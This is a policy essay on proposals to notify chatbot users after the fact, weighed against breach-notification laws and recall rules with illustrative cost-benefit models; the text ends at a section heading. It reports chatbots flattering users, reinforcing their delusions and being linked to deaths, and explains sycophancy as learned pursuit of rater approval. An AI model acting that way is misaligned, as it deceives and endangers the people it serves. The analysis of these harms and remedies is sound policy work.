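# Notifying Users Harmed by AI Chatbots After the Fact

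## The proposal to notify chatbot users and the breach laws it resembles

After-the-fact notification means telling a particular person that something has already gone wrong that involved them. Companies do this routinely after data breaches, and every US state requires organisations to write to people whose personal information they have exposed. Carmakers do it when they recall a faulty part. In December 2025, a large group of US state officials asked AI companies to do the same for chatbots by contacting users who had received answers that might have harmed them.

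A notice of this kind could help in two ways. It could lead to mitigation, where the person who gets it acts to limit the damage, for instance by seeing a doctor or dropping a plan that a chatbot encouraged. It could also work as deterrence, since the company may take more care to avoid having to send such messages. Nobody has measured either effect for a chatbot rule. Most of the evidence comes from breach-notification laws, which have existed for more than twenty years, and the rest comes from product recalls, the disclosure of medical errors and experiments on misled people. How far this evidence applies depends on how closely the chatbot proposal resembles those older duties, and it resembles them less in its details than it first appears to.

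### The letter of 9 December 2025

The proposal comes from a letter that 42 state attorneys general (2025) sent to 13 companies. Eight are best known for general-purpose products (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, xAI and Perplexity AI), and the other five for chatbots used as companions or characters (Character Technologies, Replika, its maker Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI). An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and usually the main enforcer of its consumer-protection law. The signatories included the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and American Samoa. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the group's leaders were Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, both Republicans, and Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, both Democrats.

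The attorneys general list incidents in which, they write, recent reports have implicated chatbot outputs. Five involve deaths:

- a 76-year-old from New Jersey
- a 35-year-old from Florida
- a 56-year-old from Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother, in a murder-suicide
- a 14-year-old from Florida, by suicide
- a 16-year-old from California, by suicide

The proposal also lists domestic violence, poisoning, hospital stays for psychosis and "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a chatbot repeatedly reinforces a user's false beliefs. Its footnotes cite mostly news stories, along with a federal court order and one medical case report. These sources show that serious cases exist, but not how common they are or how much the chatbot contributed to each. Eight months later, in *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) found little scientific evidence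 of a general causal link between chatbot design and emotional harm, though it thought the observed cases were serious enough to justify legislation.

The attorneys general write that in many of the incidents, the chatbot either encouraged a user's delusion or assured the user that there was no delusion. Some of these users had evidently asked whether they were delusional, and the chatbot gave them the wrong answer. A notice from the company would reach such users from outside the conversation, which another reply from the same chatbot could not do. For the users who died, a notice could only have gone to the family.

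The letter ends with 16 demands. Number 10 is a single sentence: companies should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who have received "potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs". The attorneys general do not elaborate on it. Three other demands cover nearby ground:

- Demand 3 is for recall procedures with a proven record, so that a company can withdraw a chatbot whose dangerous outputs it cannot stop.
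- Demand 9 is for a public log of incidents and a public timetable for responding to them, with 24 hours as the example for high-risk outputs. Companies would also publish the changes they made to training data and evaluations after detecting a problem, and summary statistics on complaints.
- Demand 15 is for a published protocol on whether and when the company will report conversations about illegal drug use, violent threats or self-harm to mental health professionals, police or parents.

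Demand 9 would inform the public, and demand 15 would inform people who might step in. Only demand 10 would inform the affected user, meaning the person who received the output, whether or not an injury followed. Demand 10 depends on the detection work in demand 9, since a company cannot notify anyone about an output it has not detected.

News coverage compared the proposal to data-breach notices, and the comparison has persisted, but the attorneys general never mention breach laws. The one regulatory template they cite is the recall checklist of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that oversees recalls of household goods. After a recall notice, someone can unplug a faulty heater and send it back, whereas people notified of a breach can only guard against what a stranger might do with their data. A user who has followed a chatbot's bad medical advice for a month can stop,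 as with a recalled product, but may also have to guard against later harm, as after a breach.

The letter also does not create any legal duty. The attorneys general say what the companies "should" do and ask them to commit to it. They base the request on existing state law, which includes duties to warn of risks, bans on defective products and on unfair or deceptive practices, and protections for children's privacy online. They write that they are concerned the companies are already breaking these laws, and that a developer remains responsible for finding and remedying harmful outputs after release. A court might accept that argument without concluding that the remedy must include a personal message to each user.

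### What counts as sycophantic or delusional

A sycophantic output is a chatbot answer that flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model's behavior when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", perhaps by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers. The results can include flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging them to act on impulse. The attorneys general blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they rate highly. Because people often like to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them if developers give the ratings too much weight, for instance by relying on thumbs-up clicks.

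This definition is a reasonable account of where the problem comes from, but it is hard to use as a trigger for notices. It describes a model's tendency and the reason for it, whereas a notice concerns one conversation with one person. The definition also requires that the developer did not intend the effect, which nobody can tell from a transcript.

California's legislature ran into the same difficulty while drafting a chatbot law for children, SB 1119. According to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), the April 2026 version defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or main effect of keeping the user engaged. The final version drops the word and instead requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". Someone reading the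 transcript could at least try to judge that. But the clause does not require anyone to notify the child if an operator breaks it.

"Delusional output" is the broader of the attorneys general's two terms. It covers any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", expressly including "anthropomorphic" outputs, which make the chatbot seem human. Read literally, the definition covers a wrong opening time for a museum, an invented book title, an arithmetic error, and even a short story the user asked for, since the events in it are false. It also covers a correct answer that begins with the chatbot saying it is delighted to help. The term as defined has little to do with delusion in the psychiatric sense, although the incidents described in the letter are closely related to it.

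Demand 10 therefore relies almost entirely on the words "potentially harmful" to limit which outputs require a notice, and the attorneys general give no threshold of severity or likelihood. A wrong dose of a painkiller clearly qualifies. A wrong date for a treaty probably does not, unless the user is about to take an exam, which the company will rarely know. Loose wording matters less in a request for better safety testing, because testers can start with the worst cases, but under a duty to notify, every output that meets the definition triggers a message. About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a Pew survey that JCOTS cites, so on a literal reading a large part of the country would get notices, mostly about minor errors.

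A narrower reading of demand 10 is surely closer to what the attorneys general had in mind. It would require telling people when a chatbot has fed a dangerous belief or given dangerous advice. But the wording does not limit notice to those cases, so any legislature that took up the demand would have to write the trigger almost from scratch.

### How the companies replied

The attorneys general asked each company to confirm its commitment to the changes by 16 January 2026 and to offer times for a meeting. No company appears to have published a formal reply. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the letter and no later event in *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. The Epoch Times asked Google and Character Technologies for comment but had heard from neither when it published *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys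 General Say*. Companies may well have replied to the attorneys general in private, so the lack of published replies is not good evidence that they refused. It is not publicly known whether any company accepted demand 10.

The public follow-up was enforcement, mostly against OpenAI. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Florida sued it the same month. On 14 October eight more states sued it in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida and at least four of the eight had signed the December letter. The suits allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to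 adults*).

In its public answer to the October suits, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, all of which work before or during a conversation. This suggests something about the company's focus, but it was responding to a lawsuit and not to demand 10, so it would be unfair to read much into what it left out.

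### How a breach-notification law works

California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. The other 49 states adopted modified versions, ending with Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. There is still no general federal statute, so a company that loses a national customer database has to follow dozens of similar but not identical state laws. Whether these laws have reduced identity theft is disputed. They have a fairly standard structure with six parts.

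In California, the duty to notify is triggered when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, or when there is a reasonable belief that this has happened. Under the statute, personal information typically means a name together with, for example, a Social Security number, a driving licence number, medical information, or a bank account number with its access code. In some states, unauthorised access also triggers the duty, even if nobody copied anything.

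Breach notices go to the residents whose information was involved. Many states also require a copy for the attorney general if the breach affects more than a set number of residents, which is 500 in California.

Early breach laws required companies to notify people without unreasonable delay, and many laws still use that standard. Others now set a fixed deadline, commonly between 30 and 60 days. California recently adopted a 30-day limit through SB 446, a customer notification bill signed in autumn 2025 (California governor's office, 2025). Police can usually ask a company to delay a notice that would interfere with an investigation.

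Rules on what a notice must say vary more. California's are among the most detailed. They require a letter to explain, under prescribed headings, what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do. Other states require much less.

The main exception in breach laws is for encryption. A company need not notify anyone if the thief got only encrypted data and not the key. Most states, though not California, also have a risk-of-harm threshold, which excuses notice when the company investigates the incident and judges it unlikely to hurt anyone. The threshold spares people pointless letters, but it also lets the company that had the breach decide how serious it was.

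State attorneys general are the main enforcers of breach laws and can seek penalties for late or missing notices. In Florida, these penalties can reach $500,000 for a single breach. A few states, including California, also let injured customers sue.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, instead sets separate thresholds for notifying the regulator and the people affected. Article 33 requires the organisation that controls the data to report a breach to its national data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the affected people only when the risk to them is likely to be high, and to do so without undue delay and in plain language. The organisation doesn't have to tell them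 if encryption protected the data or if later action has removed the high risk. If individual messages would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. If the authority finds that the organisation has misjudged the risk, it can order the organisation to tell people.

Demand 10 has little of this, only a trigger (too broad, as noted above), a class of recipients, and the word "promptly" for a deadline. It omits what the notice should contain, when a company may skip it, and what happens to a company that ignores the requirement. Most of these gaps would be easy to fill by borrowing from the breach laws.

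Breach laws are not much help in deciding what should trigger a notice to chatbot users, which is the hard part. After a breach, an investigator checks server logs to find out whether a stranger took any of the data listed in the law. That is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain. With a chatbot, a person or a piece of software has to review a conversation and judge whether the answers were false or flattering and whether they could have hurt this particular user, and two careful reviewers could disagree. To find these cases at all, the company would also have to keep and search private conversations on a large scale, which is an odd requirement for a law modelled on privacy protection. The GDPR sets a low bar for telling the regulator about a breach and a high one for telling the person affected. This seems the better starting point for chatbots because it does not require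 the company to write to the user in every doubtful case.

### Warnings, reminders, referrals and reports

Several other kinds of message resemble after-the-fact notification, and legislators have been much keener on them.

In Demand 4 of their letter, the attorneys general call for a permanently visible warning on the screen where the user types. This warning is the same for everybody and appears before anything has happened, so it contains no information about what a chatbot did to a particular person.

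Reminders that the user is talking to a machine also go out regardless of what the chatbot has done. California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) would have required reminders much more often, with a pop-up at login, every 30 minutes, and whenever the user asked for one or sought medical, financial or legal advice.

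A crisis referral gives a user the number of a suicide hotline or a similar service. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for making these referrals when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The referral is personal and may save a life, but it is prompted by something the user wrote. A chatbot could encourage a user's despair for a week, give the hotline number when the user mentions suicide, and never tell the user that its earlier answers were wrong.

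A report to a regulator comes after the event and concerns what the chatbot did, but the affected user may never learn that it exists, particularly if the law makes it confidential.

### What chatbot laws require, and who gets told

Chatbot legislation grew quickly in 2026. JCOTS counted around 100 bills in 34 states, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most of the bills share provisions such as disclosure that the chatbot is not human, crisis protocols, extra protection for minors and periodic safety reports. Neither JCOTS's list of common provisions nor its own recommendations include notice to affected users. Under the recommendations, users would report harmful conversations to the company, and the company would report incidents to state health agencies. Federal legislation is similar. JCOTS describes four bills in Congress, none of which had become law when it wrote. The KIDS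 Act had advanced furthest, passing the House with provisions for reminders and crisis resources for minors.

The table compares the main state measures with the EU's AI Act. Two of the state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address the most capable AI models in general rather than chatbots specifically.

| Measure | What the company must report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
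|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 796 | Death, suicide attempt, psychiatric emergency or serious injury arising from chatbot use | Attorney General, in confidence, within 15 days | Not enacted; sent for study |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safeguards against suicidal content | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 2027 | Law since October 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | A child's death or serious self-harm | A parent, if practicable | Law since September 2026; notice duty starts July 2027 |
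| California AB 2023 | Companion bill to SB 1119 | – | Not enacted; on the inactive file since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | State regulators, within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
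| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days | Adopted 2024; main high-risk duties not yet in application |

The laws in the last three rows do little for a person misled by a chatbot. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, and one user's delusional spiral falls far short of that. Article 73 applies only to uses that the EU classes as high-risk, such as hiring or medical devices, and an ordinary conversation with a general chatbot usually isn't one of them.

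Virginia's bill comes closest in the table to a workable incident trigger for chatbots. Its sponsor, Senator Durant, listed outcomes instead of using words like "delusional": death, a suicide attempt, self-harm needing medical attention, a psychiatric emergency leading to urgent treatment, or serious physical injury. An operator with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide would have had 15 days from learning of such an incident to tell the Attorney General what happened, why it thought the chatbot was connected, and what it had done in response. If it learned that a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to make reasonable efforts to alert emergency services. Penalties would have run up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The list has the clarity that demand 10 lacks, but it leaves out users whose harm was less severe.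 Injured users would have learned nothing from the reports, which were to be confidential, with only aggregate figures open to publication. The General Assembly sent the bill to JCOTS for study instead of passing it.

None of these measures requires a company to tell an affected adult that a chatbot's past answers were or may have been harmful. SB 1119 comes closest, but only for children. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026, and it entered the statute book the same day (CalMatters, 2026). Its sister bill, AB 2023, went to the inactive file on 30 August (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026), and the legislative session has since ended.

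The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has two provisions on telling parents, both starting on 1 July 2027. One applies before any injury. If an operator determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must connect the child directly to a crisis line, notify the parent (if the accounts are linked and the notice would not itself endanger the child), or do both. An operator can therefore comply without contacting the parent.

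The other provision requires true after-the-fact notification. An operator that knows a child user has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can and has not already done so. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could help a family work out what happened. The quoted phrase could mean that the conversations led to the harm, or only that the operator learned of the harm from them. On the second reading, the duty applies even when the chatbot's answers were faultless, and the notice informs the parent about the child more than it admits fault in the product. On either reading, the provision does not specify what the operator must tell the parent, so a message that never mentions the chatbot's answers might well satisfy it.

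The April version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Judiciary analysed, went further. It gave an operator 12 hours to notify the parent on a linked account once the child's account showed a substantial risk of a "covered harm", which included physical injury, severe psychological harm and financial loss. By September the 12-hour limit was gone, the advance warning applied only to suicide and self-harm, and the crisis line had become an alternative to telling the parent. According to the California Assembly's July analysis, *SB 1119*, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill over "overly prescriptive and burdensome compliance obligations", but this does not prove that their opposition led to these changes.

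The Act also gives families no right to sue over the surviving duty, which is to notify a parent after a death or serious self-harm. Families can sue only over the sections on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, disclosures and harmful chatbot behaviour, and the duty to notify is in a different section. A parent who never got the notice would have to rely on a public prosecutor to take up the case. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the Act and $15,000 for an intentional one.

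## Theory: how a notice could reduce harm or change a developer's conduct

A parent who learns under SB 1119 that their child has seriously self-harmed may be able to get help before it happens again. If the child has died, the notice could reduce harm only by making the company more careful with other people's children. Mitigation depends on what the recipient does, but deterrence could work even if most recipients deleted the message unread, provided that journalists, lawyers or regulators took an interest, because it depends on the consequences for the company.

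### The mitigation chain

For a notice to help its recipient, the person has to read it, understand it and act on it, and the action has to work. Each step happens only some of the time, so the chances multiply. Even then, the notice can only prevent harm that is still avoidable when it arrives. From this benefit one has to subtract the cost of sending the notice and the harm it does to people who get it by mistake. Per notice sent:

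net benefit = s × (r × u × a × w × H) − c − (1 − s) × r × f

Here *s* is the share of recipients who are affected users. The letters *r*, *u*, *a* and *w* are the chances that a recipient reads the notice, understands it, acts on it, and acts successfully, each assuming the previous step happened. *H* is the harm that can still be avoided, *c* is the cost of sending, and *f* is the harm the notice does to an unaffected person who reads it.

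Suppose a company writes to people who may have received bad advice about a medicine. The numbers here are illustrative. Half of the recipients read the notice, 80% of those understand it, a quarter of those act, and the action works half the time. A notice to an affected user therefore has a 5% chance of preventing the avoidable harm. If that harm is worth $2,000, the notice is worth $100 to that user. Only 30% of recipients are affected, so the average benefit per notice is $30. Each notice costs $2 to send, and each unaffected reader suffers $40 worth of worry and wasted time.

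| Case | Benefit | Cost of sending | False-alarm harm | Net per notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $30 | $2 | $14 | $14 |
| Half as many readers act | $15 | $2 | $14 | −$1 |
| Half as many recipients read it | $15 | $2 | $7 | $6 |
| Half as many recipients are affected users | $15 | $2 | $17 | −$4 |

Halving the success rate at any link halves the benefit but doesn't necessarily reduce the harm, so one weak link can make a useful notice harmful. It is less damaging if few people read the notice than if few act on it, because a false alarm doesn't worry people who never read it. With the starting numbers, notices do more good than harm only if at least about 18% of recipients are affected users.

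In *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches*, the economists Lenard and Rubin (2005) estimated the benefit of notifying people about a data breach. They began with an estimate attributed to Visa that criminals misuse about 2% of compromised cards. At around $1,000 per victim, the expected loss was $20 per person. They halved this because companies take time to discover a breach and work out whose data is missing, which left a benefit of $10 per notice. A second method, based on a national survey of identity theft, gave $7.50. A letter cost about $2 to send, but they thought the recipient's own costs mattered more. Closing accounts and placing fraud alerts could easily take more than $20 worth of trouble, so they thought most people who ignored a breach notice were being sensible.

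Lenard and Rubin had no data on how many recipients act on a notice, so they left that step out of their estimate and noted that the true benefit was probably lower. According to their own sources, only about 14% of identity theft victims had asked for a fraud alert. If the same share of notice recipients acted, and the rest got no benefit, the estimated benefit would fall from $10 to $1.40, which is less than the cost of the letter. This calculation is crude, since recipients can also protect themselves by reading their bank statements more carefully, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the share who act.

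Their figure is low partly because businesses bore about $50 billion of the estimated $55 billion annual cost of identity theft, and cardholders were liable for at most $50 of fraudulent charges. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, since nobody refunds a person who stopped taking a heart medicine on a chatbot's advice. The avoidable harm in a serious chatbot case could be hundreds of times larger than in a typical card breach, and a large enough *H* can justify a notice that few people act on.

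Lenard and Rubin also worried that people might overreact to a stream of breach notices by moving from online accounts back to paper ones, where fraud took 114 days to detect on average instead of 18 and cost $4,543 instead of $551. Similarly, a user who learns that a chatbot was wrong about one drug may also discard its correct advice to see a doctor about a lump.

### A recipient who can act, and harm still to come

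The formula assumes that the recipient can do something useful. In *Optimizing Breach Notification* (2021), the legal scholars Verstraete and Zarsky doubt this even for data breaches. They argue that everyone should monitor their credit and freeze it when they don't need it, so a notice adds little for people who already do. Some harms, such as distress at losing control of one's information, have no remedy. Their clearest case for notice is a stolen password, which the owner can change in minutes on every site where they used it.

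A wrong drug dose is like the stolen password in that one message can correct the error. One message is less likely to correct a delusional spiral, because someone whom a chatbot has encouraged for weeks to believe in a conspiracy may well see a message from the company as part of it. The people with the most to lose may therefore be the least able to use the notice. If so, the calculation above is wrong, because it multiplied one average by another.

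Suppose that half of the affected users have mild cases, with $400 of avoidable harm and a 45% chance of acting, and the other half have severe cases, with $3,600 of avoidable harm and a 5% chance of acting. The averages are still $2,000 and 25%, but the benefit per notice falls from $30 to about $11, and after the costs the notice does more harm than good. A pilot study that reported only average response rates would not reveal this.

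Breach laws partly make up for recipients who don't act on a notice by requiring companies to alert institutions as well. Florida, for example, requires companies to tell the credit agencies about some breaches, so that the agencies can watch for fraud even if the customer does nothing. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot user would be a relative or a doctor, but the company usually doesn't know who these people are, and telling them would expose a private conversation.

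The theory also assumes that a notice arrives in time to reduce harm. After a data theft, some time often passes before anyone misuses the data, and a notice can arrive during that time. In the survey data that Lenard and Rubin used, 67% of victims who discovered the fraud within five months had no out-of-pocket costs, compared with 40% of those who took six months or more. Some of that difference may arise because simple frauds are easier to spot. Verstraete and Zarsky add that a late notice is usually futile but can sometimes help, because some criminals hold on to stolen data until people have stopped paying attention.

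Harm from a chatbot often builds up during the conversation, and the company may not learn of the problem until somebody has been hurt. If harm accumulates evenly over 30 days and the notice arrives on day 24, at most a fifth of it is still avoidable. If the company had detected the problem on day 2, it could have stopped the chatbot then, which would probably have done more good than any later notice. After-the-fact notification therefore reduces harm most when the user still holds a false belief after the conversation and either has not acted on it or can still reverse course. Examples are a wrong dose in a long-term prescription, a mistaken legal deadline, or a plan to put savings into a worthless invention.

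### The deterrence chain

For deterrence, what matters is the company's own yearly cost:

total cost = spending on care + (p × d × D)

where *p* is the chance of an incident, *d* is the chance that the company detects and discloses it, and *D* is the cost of disclosure, including lost customers and lawsuits. The company gains from each further safety measure for as long as the measure reduces p × d × D by more than it costs.

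Raising the cost of disclosure is supposed to deter harm by making more safety testing worth paying for. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million and that it detects and discloses half of its incidents. A round of safety testing costs $150,000 and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 6%. This saves 4% × 50% × $10 million, or $200,000, so the company pays for the testing. A second round at the same price would cut the chance from 6% to 4% and save only $100,000, so the company stops after one. If a new law doubled the cost of disclosure to $20 million, the second round would save $200,000 and the company would pay for it too.

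*Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) builds a fuller version of this model, in which a company and its customers each try to minimise their own costs. The company first chooses how much to spend on preventing a breach. If one happens anyway, it must pay to investigate. If it discloses the breach, it also bears the cost of notifying and supporting customers, the damage to its reputation, and whatever share of the customers' losses it has to compensate. A survey cited in the paper put the average cost of a breach at $5.4 million, including about $0.4 million for investigation. On those figures, which come from a small sample of firms, a breach that nobody heard about would cost the company only 7% as much as a public one.

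In their model, notice fatigue also weakens deterrence. As customers get used to breach notices, each breach does less damage to the company's reputation, so the company has less reason to spend money on preventing the next one or on helping people after it. Sending notices about trivial incidents could therefore weaken both chains.

Romanosky and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best level of liability makes the company pay for some but not all of its customers' losses. Customers can also reduce their losses, and they would have no reason to do so if they expected full compensation. That reasoning seems weak for the worst chatbot harms, since few people would be careless about a drug dose because they expected a payout.

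Disclosure could hurt a chatbot company surprisingly little. A large data breach produces a million letters and a news story, whereas Demand 10 would produce a steady trickle of private messages, each about a different conversation, and hardly any would interest a newspaper. The pressure to change would have to come from lawsuits, since users who receive a notice learn that they may have grounds to sue, or from publishing the totals. Published totals are also flawed, because the company that searches hardest for harmful outputs will report the most.

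Verstraete and Zarsky stress how much luck affects these penalties. Two companies with equally good security can fare differently because a determined hacker chose one of them, and the damage to reputation may depend on what else was in the news that week. They think it is unfair to punish a careful company for bad luck. This objection is weaker for chatbots because the company trained the system itself and there is usually no outside attacker. Over hundreds of millions of conversations, the rate of harmful outputs depends much more on design than on chance, although press coverage would still depend on luck.

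A company can also reduce incidents by offering less. Lenard and Rubin describe how the data brokers ChoicePoint and LexisNexis restricted access to personal records after their breaches, and they thought these restrictions left consumers worse off on balance. Similarly, a chatbot that refused all medical questions would never give dangerous medical advice, but it would also never tell anyone to go to hospital. The equation for total cost includes the reduction in dangerous advice but not the loss of useful advice.

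### Why a company might look less

In the example above, doubling the cost of disclosure led the company to buy a second round of testing, but it could have cut its monitoring instead. With a 6% chance of an incident, half of incidents detected, and a disclosure cost of $20 million, its expected disclosure cost is $600,000. The second round of testing costs $150,000 and saves $200,000, for a gain of $50,000. Cutting monitoring so that it detects only a quarter of incidents saves $300,000, plus whatever the company no longer spends on monitoring. After that cut, the second round of testing would save only $100,000, so the company would not buy it. The higher disclosure cost would then have reduced detection without increasing care.

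Romanosky and colleagues deliberately set aside undisclosed breaches, partly because privacy lawyers told them that firms are well aware of the penalties for hiding one. In the equation, they treat *d* as 1. This may be tolerable for data breaches, which outsiders often discover. Romanosky and colleagues mention that a payment card processor alerted the retailer Neiman Marcus to its breach and that police alerted Target. A company also wants to know about a thief in its network for its own sake.

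Outsiders are much less likely to find a harmful chatbot conversation. Usually only the user and the company can see it, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. The company would still have some reasons to look, such as improving the product and finding problems before a plaintiff's lawyer does. But it could also keep conversations for less time or define "potentially harmful" narrowly, and it could defend either choice on respectable grounds, since shorter retention, for example, does protect privacy.

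Verstraete and Zarsky expect a similar problem with data breaches. Building on work by Paul Schwartz and Edward Janger, they argue that a notice meant to damage a company's reputation encourages under-reporting, especially where the company can plausibly claim that the law doesn't require disclosure. Customers are then harmed because they never learn that they should protect themselves. In their most striking example, ransomware, criminals lock a company out of its data and demand money. Paying quickly may keep the incident below the threshold for notice, so a notification law can encourage companies to fund the criminals.

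### Audits, penalties and safe harbours

One obvious remedy is auditing, which Laube and Böhme (2016) model in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*. In their model, a regulator requires companies to report breaches, audits them, and penalises those with unreported breaches. They assume that companies have little reason to report voluntarily. The main difficulty is that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never knew about it. Punishing only proven concealment gives companies a reason to stay ignorant, while punishing every unreported breach also penalises honest companies that missed one. Laube and Böhme conclude that, even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting helps, it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

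As a rough calculation, suppose disclosure costs $20 million and auditors find one in ten undisclosed incidents. A company that cares only about money will prefer not to know unless the penalty exceeds $200 million, which is 400 times Florida's maximum for missing breach notices. A public scandal over the cover-up would add to the penalty, and managers may fear personal disgrace, so the fine itself could probably be much lower than $200 million. But if disclosure were that expensive, the fine would still have to be much higher than current fines.

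Strict audits can also lead companies to put too much effort into detection. In a companion model, Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, find that companies under a reporting duty may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. The size of this shift depends on how the regulator enforces the duty, and under some conditions the rule still leaves society better off. In theory, then, a notification law need not discourage companies from looking for problems. Whether they look too little or too much depends on enforcement, which demand 10 lacks.

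Both of these models concern reports to authorities, and an audit of a chatbot company would be harder than the ones they describe. Reviewers can disagree about whether a conversation called for a notice, so the company could contest almost any individual finding. If independent reviewers agreed on which cases in a random sample were dangerous, the company would have more trouble explaining why it had missed 80% of them.

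A safe harbour encourages companies to report incidents by reducing the legal risk of doing so. Verstraete and Zarsky suggest two tiers like the GDPR's, with notices to individuals only about serious breaches where the recipient could do something useful. Companies would report everything, even near misses, to a central authority, and might get immunity for incidents that were not their fault. Immunity gives companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents, but also less reason to prevent them. Limiting it to faultless incidents helps only if somebody can determine fault. For chatbots, it might be more workable to grant immunity to companies that had carried out an agreed level of monitoring, which an auditor can verify without judging each conversation.

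They also suggest letting some breach notices omit the company's name, so that customers could protect themselves without the notice hurting the company. This would not work for chatbots, because a user needs to know which conversation contained the error, and identifying the conversation reveals the company.

Deterrence and mitigation also call for different notices. To deter, a notice should describe the company's carelessness and reach a wide audience, and it can arrive late. A notice meant to mitigate harm should arrive quickly and focus on what the recipient should do. In either case, a company that fears a lawsuit will avoid admitting fault, and its lawyers may remove the statement that the chatbot's answer was false, which is what a misled user most needs to know.

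### The right to know, and the case against mandated disclosure

Some people would support notices even if they reduced no harm. Verstraete and Zarsky compare a breach victim to a landowner, who would expect to hear about a trespass whether or not it did damage. On this view, personal data is so closely tied to the person that its owner has a claim to know where it has gone. They add that a notice can serve as an apology and a first step towards making amends, at least when the company was at fault.

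The argument needs some changes for chatbots, because the user has lost no data and was present for the whole conversation. But the user doesn't know that the company later judged the answers to be wrong. There is a good case that knowing this matters more than knowing where a stolen file is. A false answer can become a belief and shape later decisions, and someone who doesn't know the source was faulty has no particular reason to reconsider. A company that knows its answers were wrong and doesn't tell the user leaves them deceived by its own product.

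But the right to know doesn't determine which errors deserve a notice. If it covers every false statement, users would get the same flood of trivial messages that a literal reading of demand 10 would produce. Fulfilling the right also depends on part of the mitigation chain, because recipients must read and understand the notice to learn of the error, even if they don't need to act on it.

General critics of disclosure have their strongest point here. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have long argued that legislators keep requiring companies to disclose information and that this hardly ever helps. Disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good", Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) blame the politics behind these rules, the incentives of the companies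 that carry them out, and ordinary people's limited ability to use the information. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to decide which problems really need a regulatory response and then work out what kind would help. For chatbots, that might mean safety standards and fines instead of notices. Verstraete and Zarsky partly agree. They consider notices a second-best way to deter companies, after direct penalties, but note that fines can take a long time to impose.

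*Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, argues that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure does seem to work. Ben-Shahar's examples include fine print and the long terms that people click through, whereas a good after-the-fact notice is short, personal and about something that has already happened. It might tell a user that the dose a chatbot gave them on Tuesday was ten times too high. The professors' critique applies fully to a broad duty to notify, which would turn notices into more fine print, but much less to a narrow one. It also barely addresses deterrence, which can work through a few lawyers and reporters even when the public ignores the notices.

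Verstraete and Zarsky suggest letting people register in advance to receive full information about breaches, while everyone else would be spared duplicate notices. A chatbot company could offer the same choice as an account setting. The setting would respect the wishes of curious and careful users with little burden, but someone in the middle of a delusional spiral is unlikely to have switched it on.

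## Statistical studies of whether breach-notification laws reduced harm

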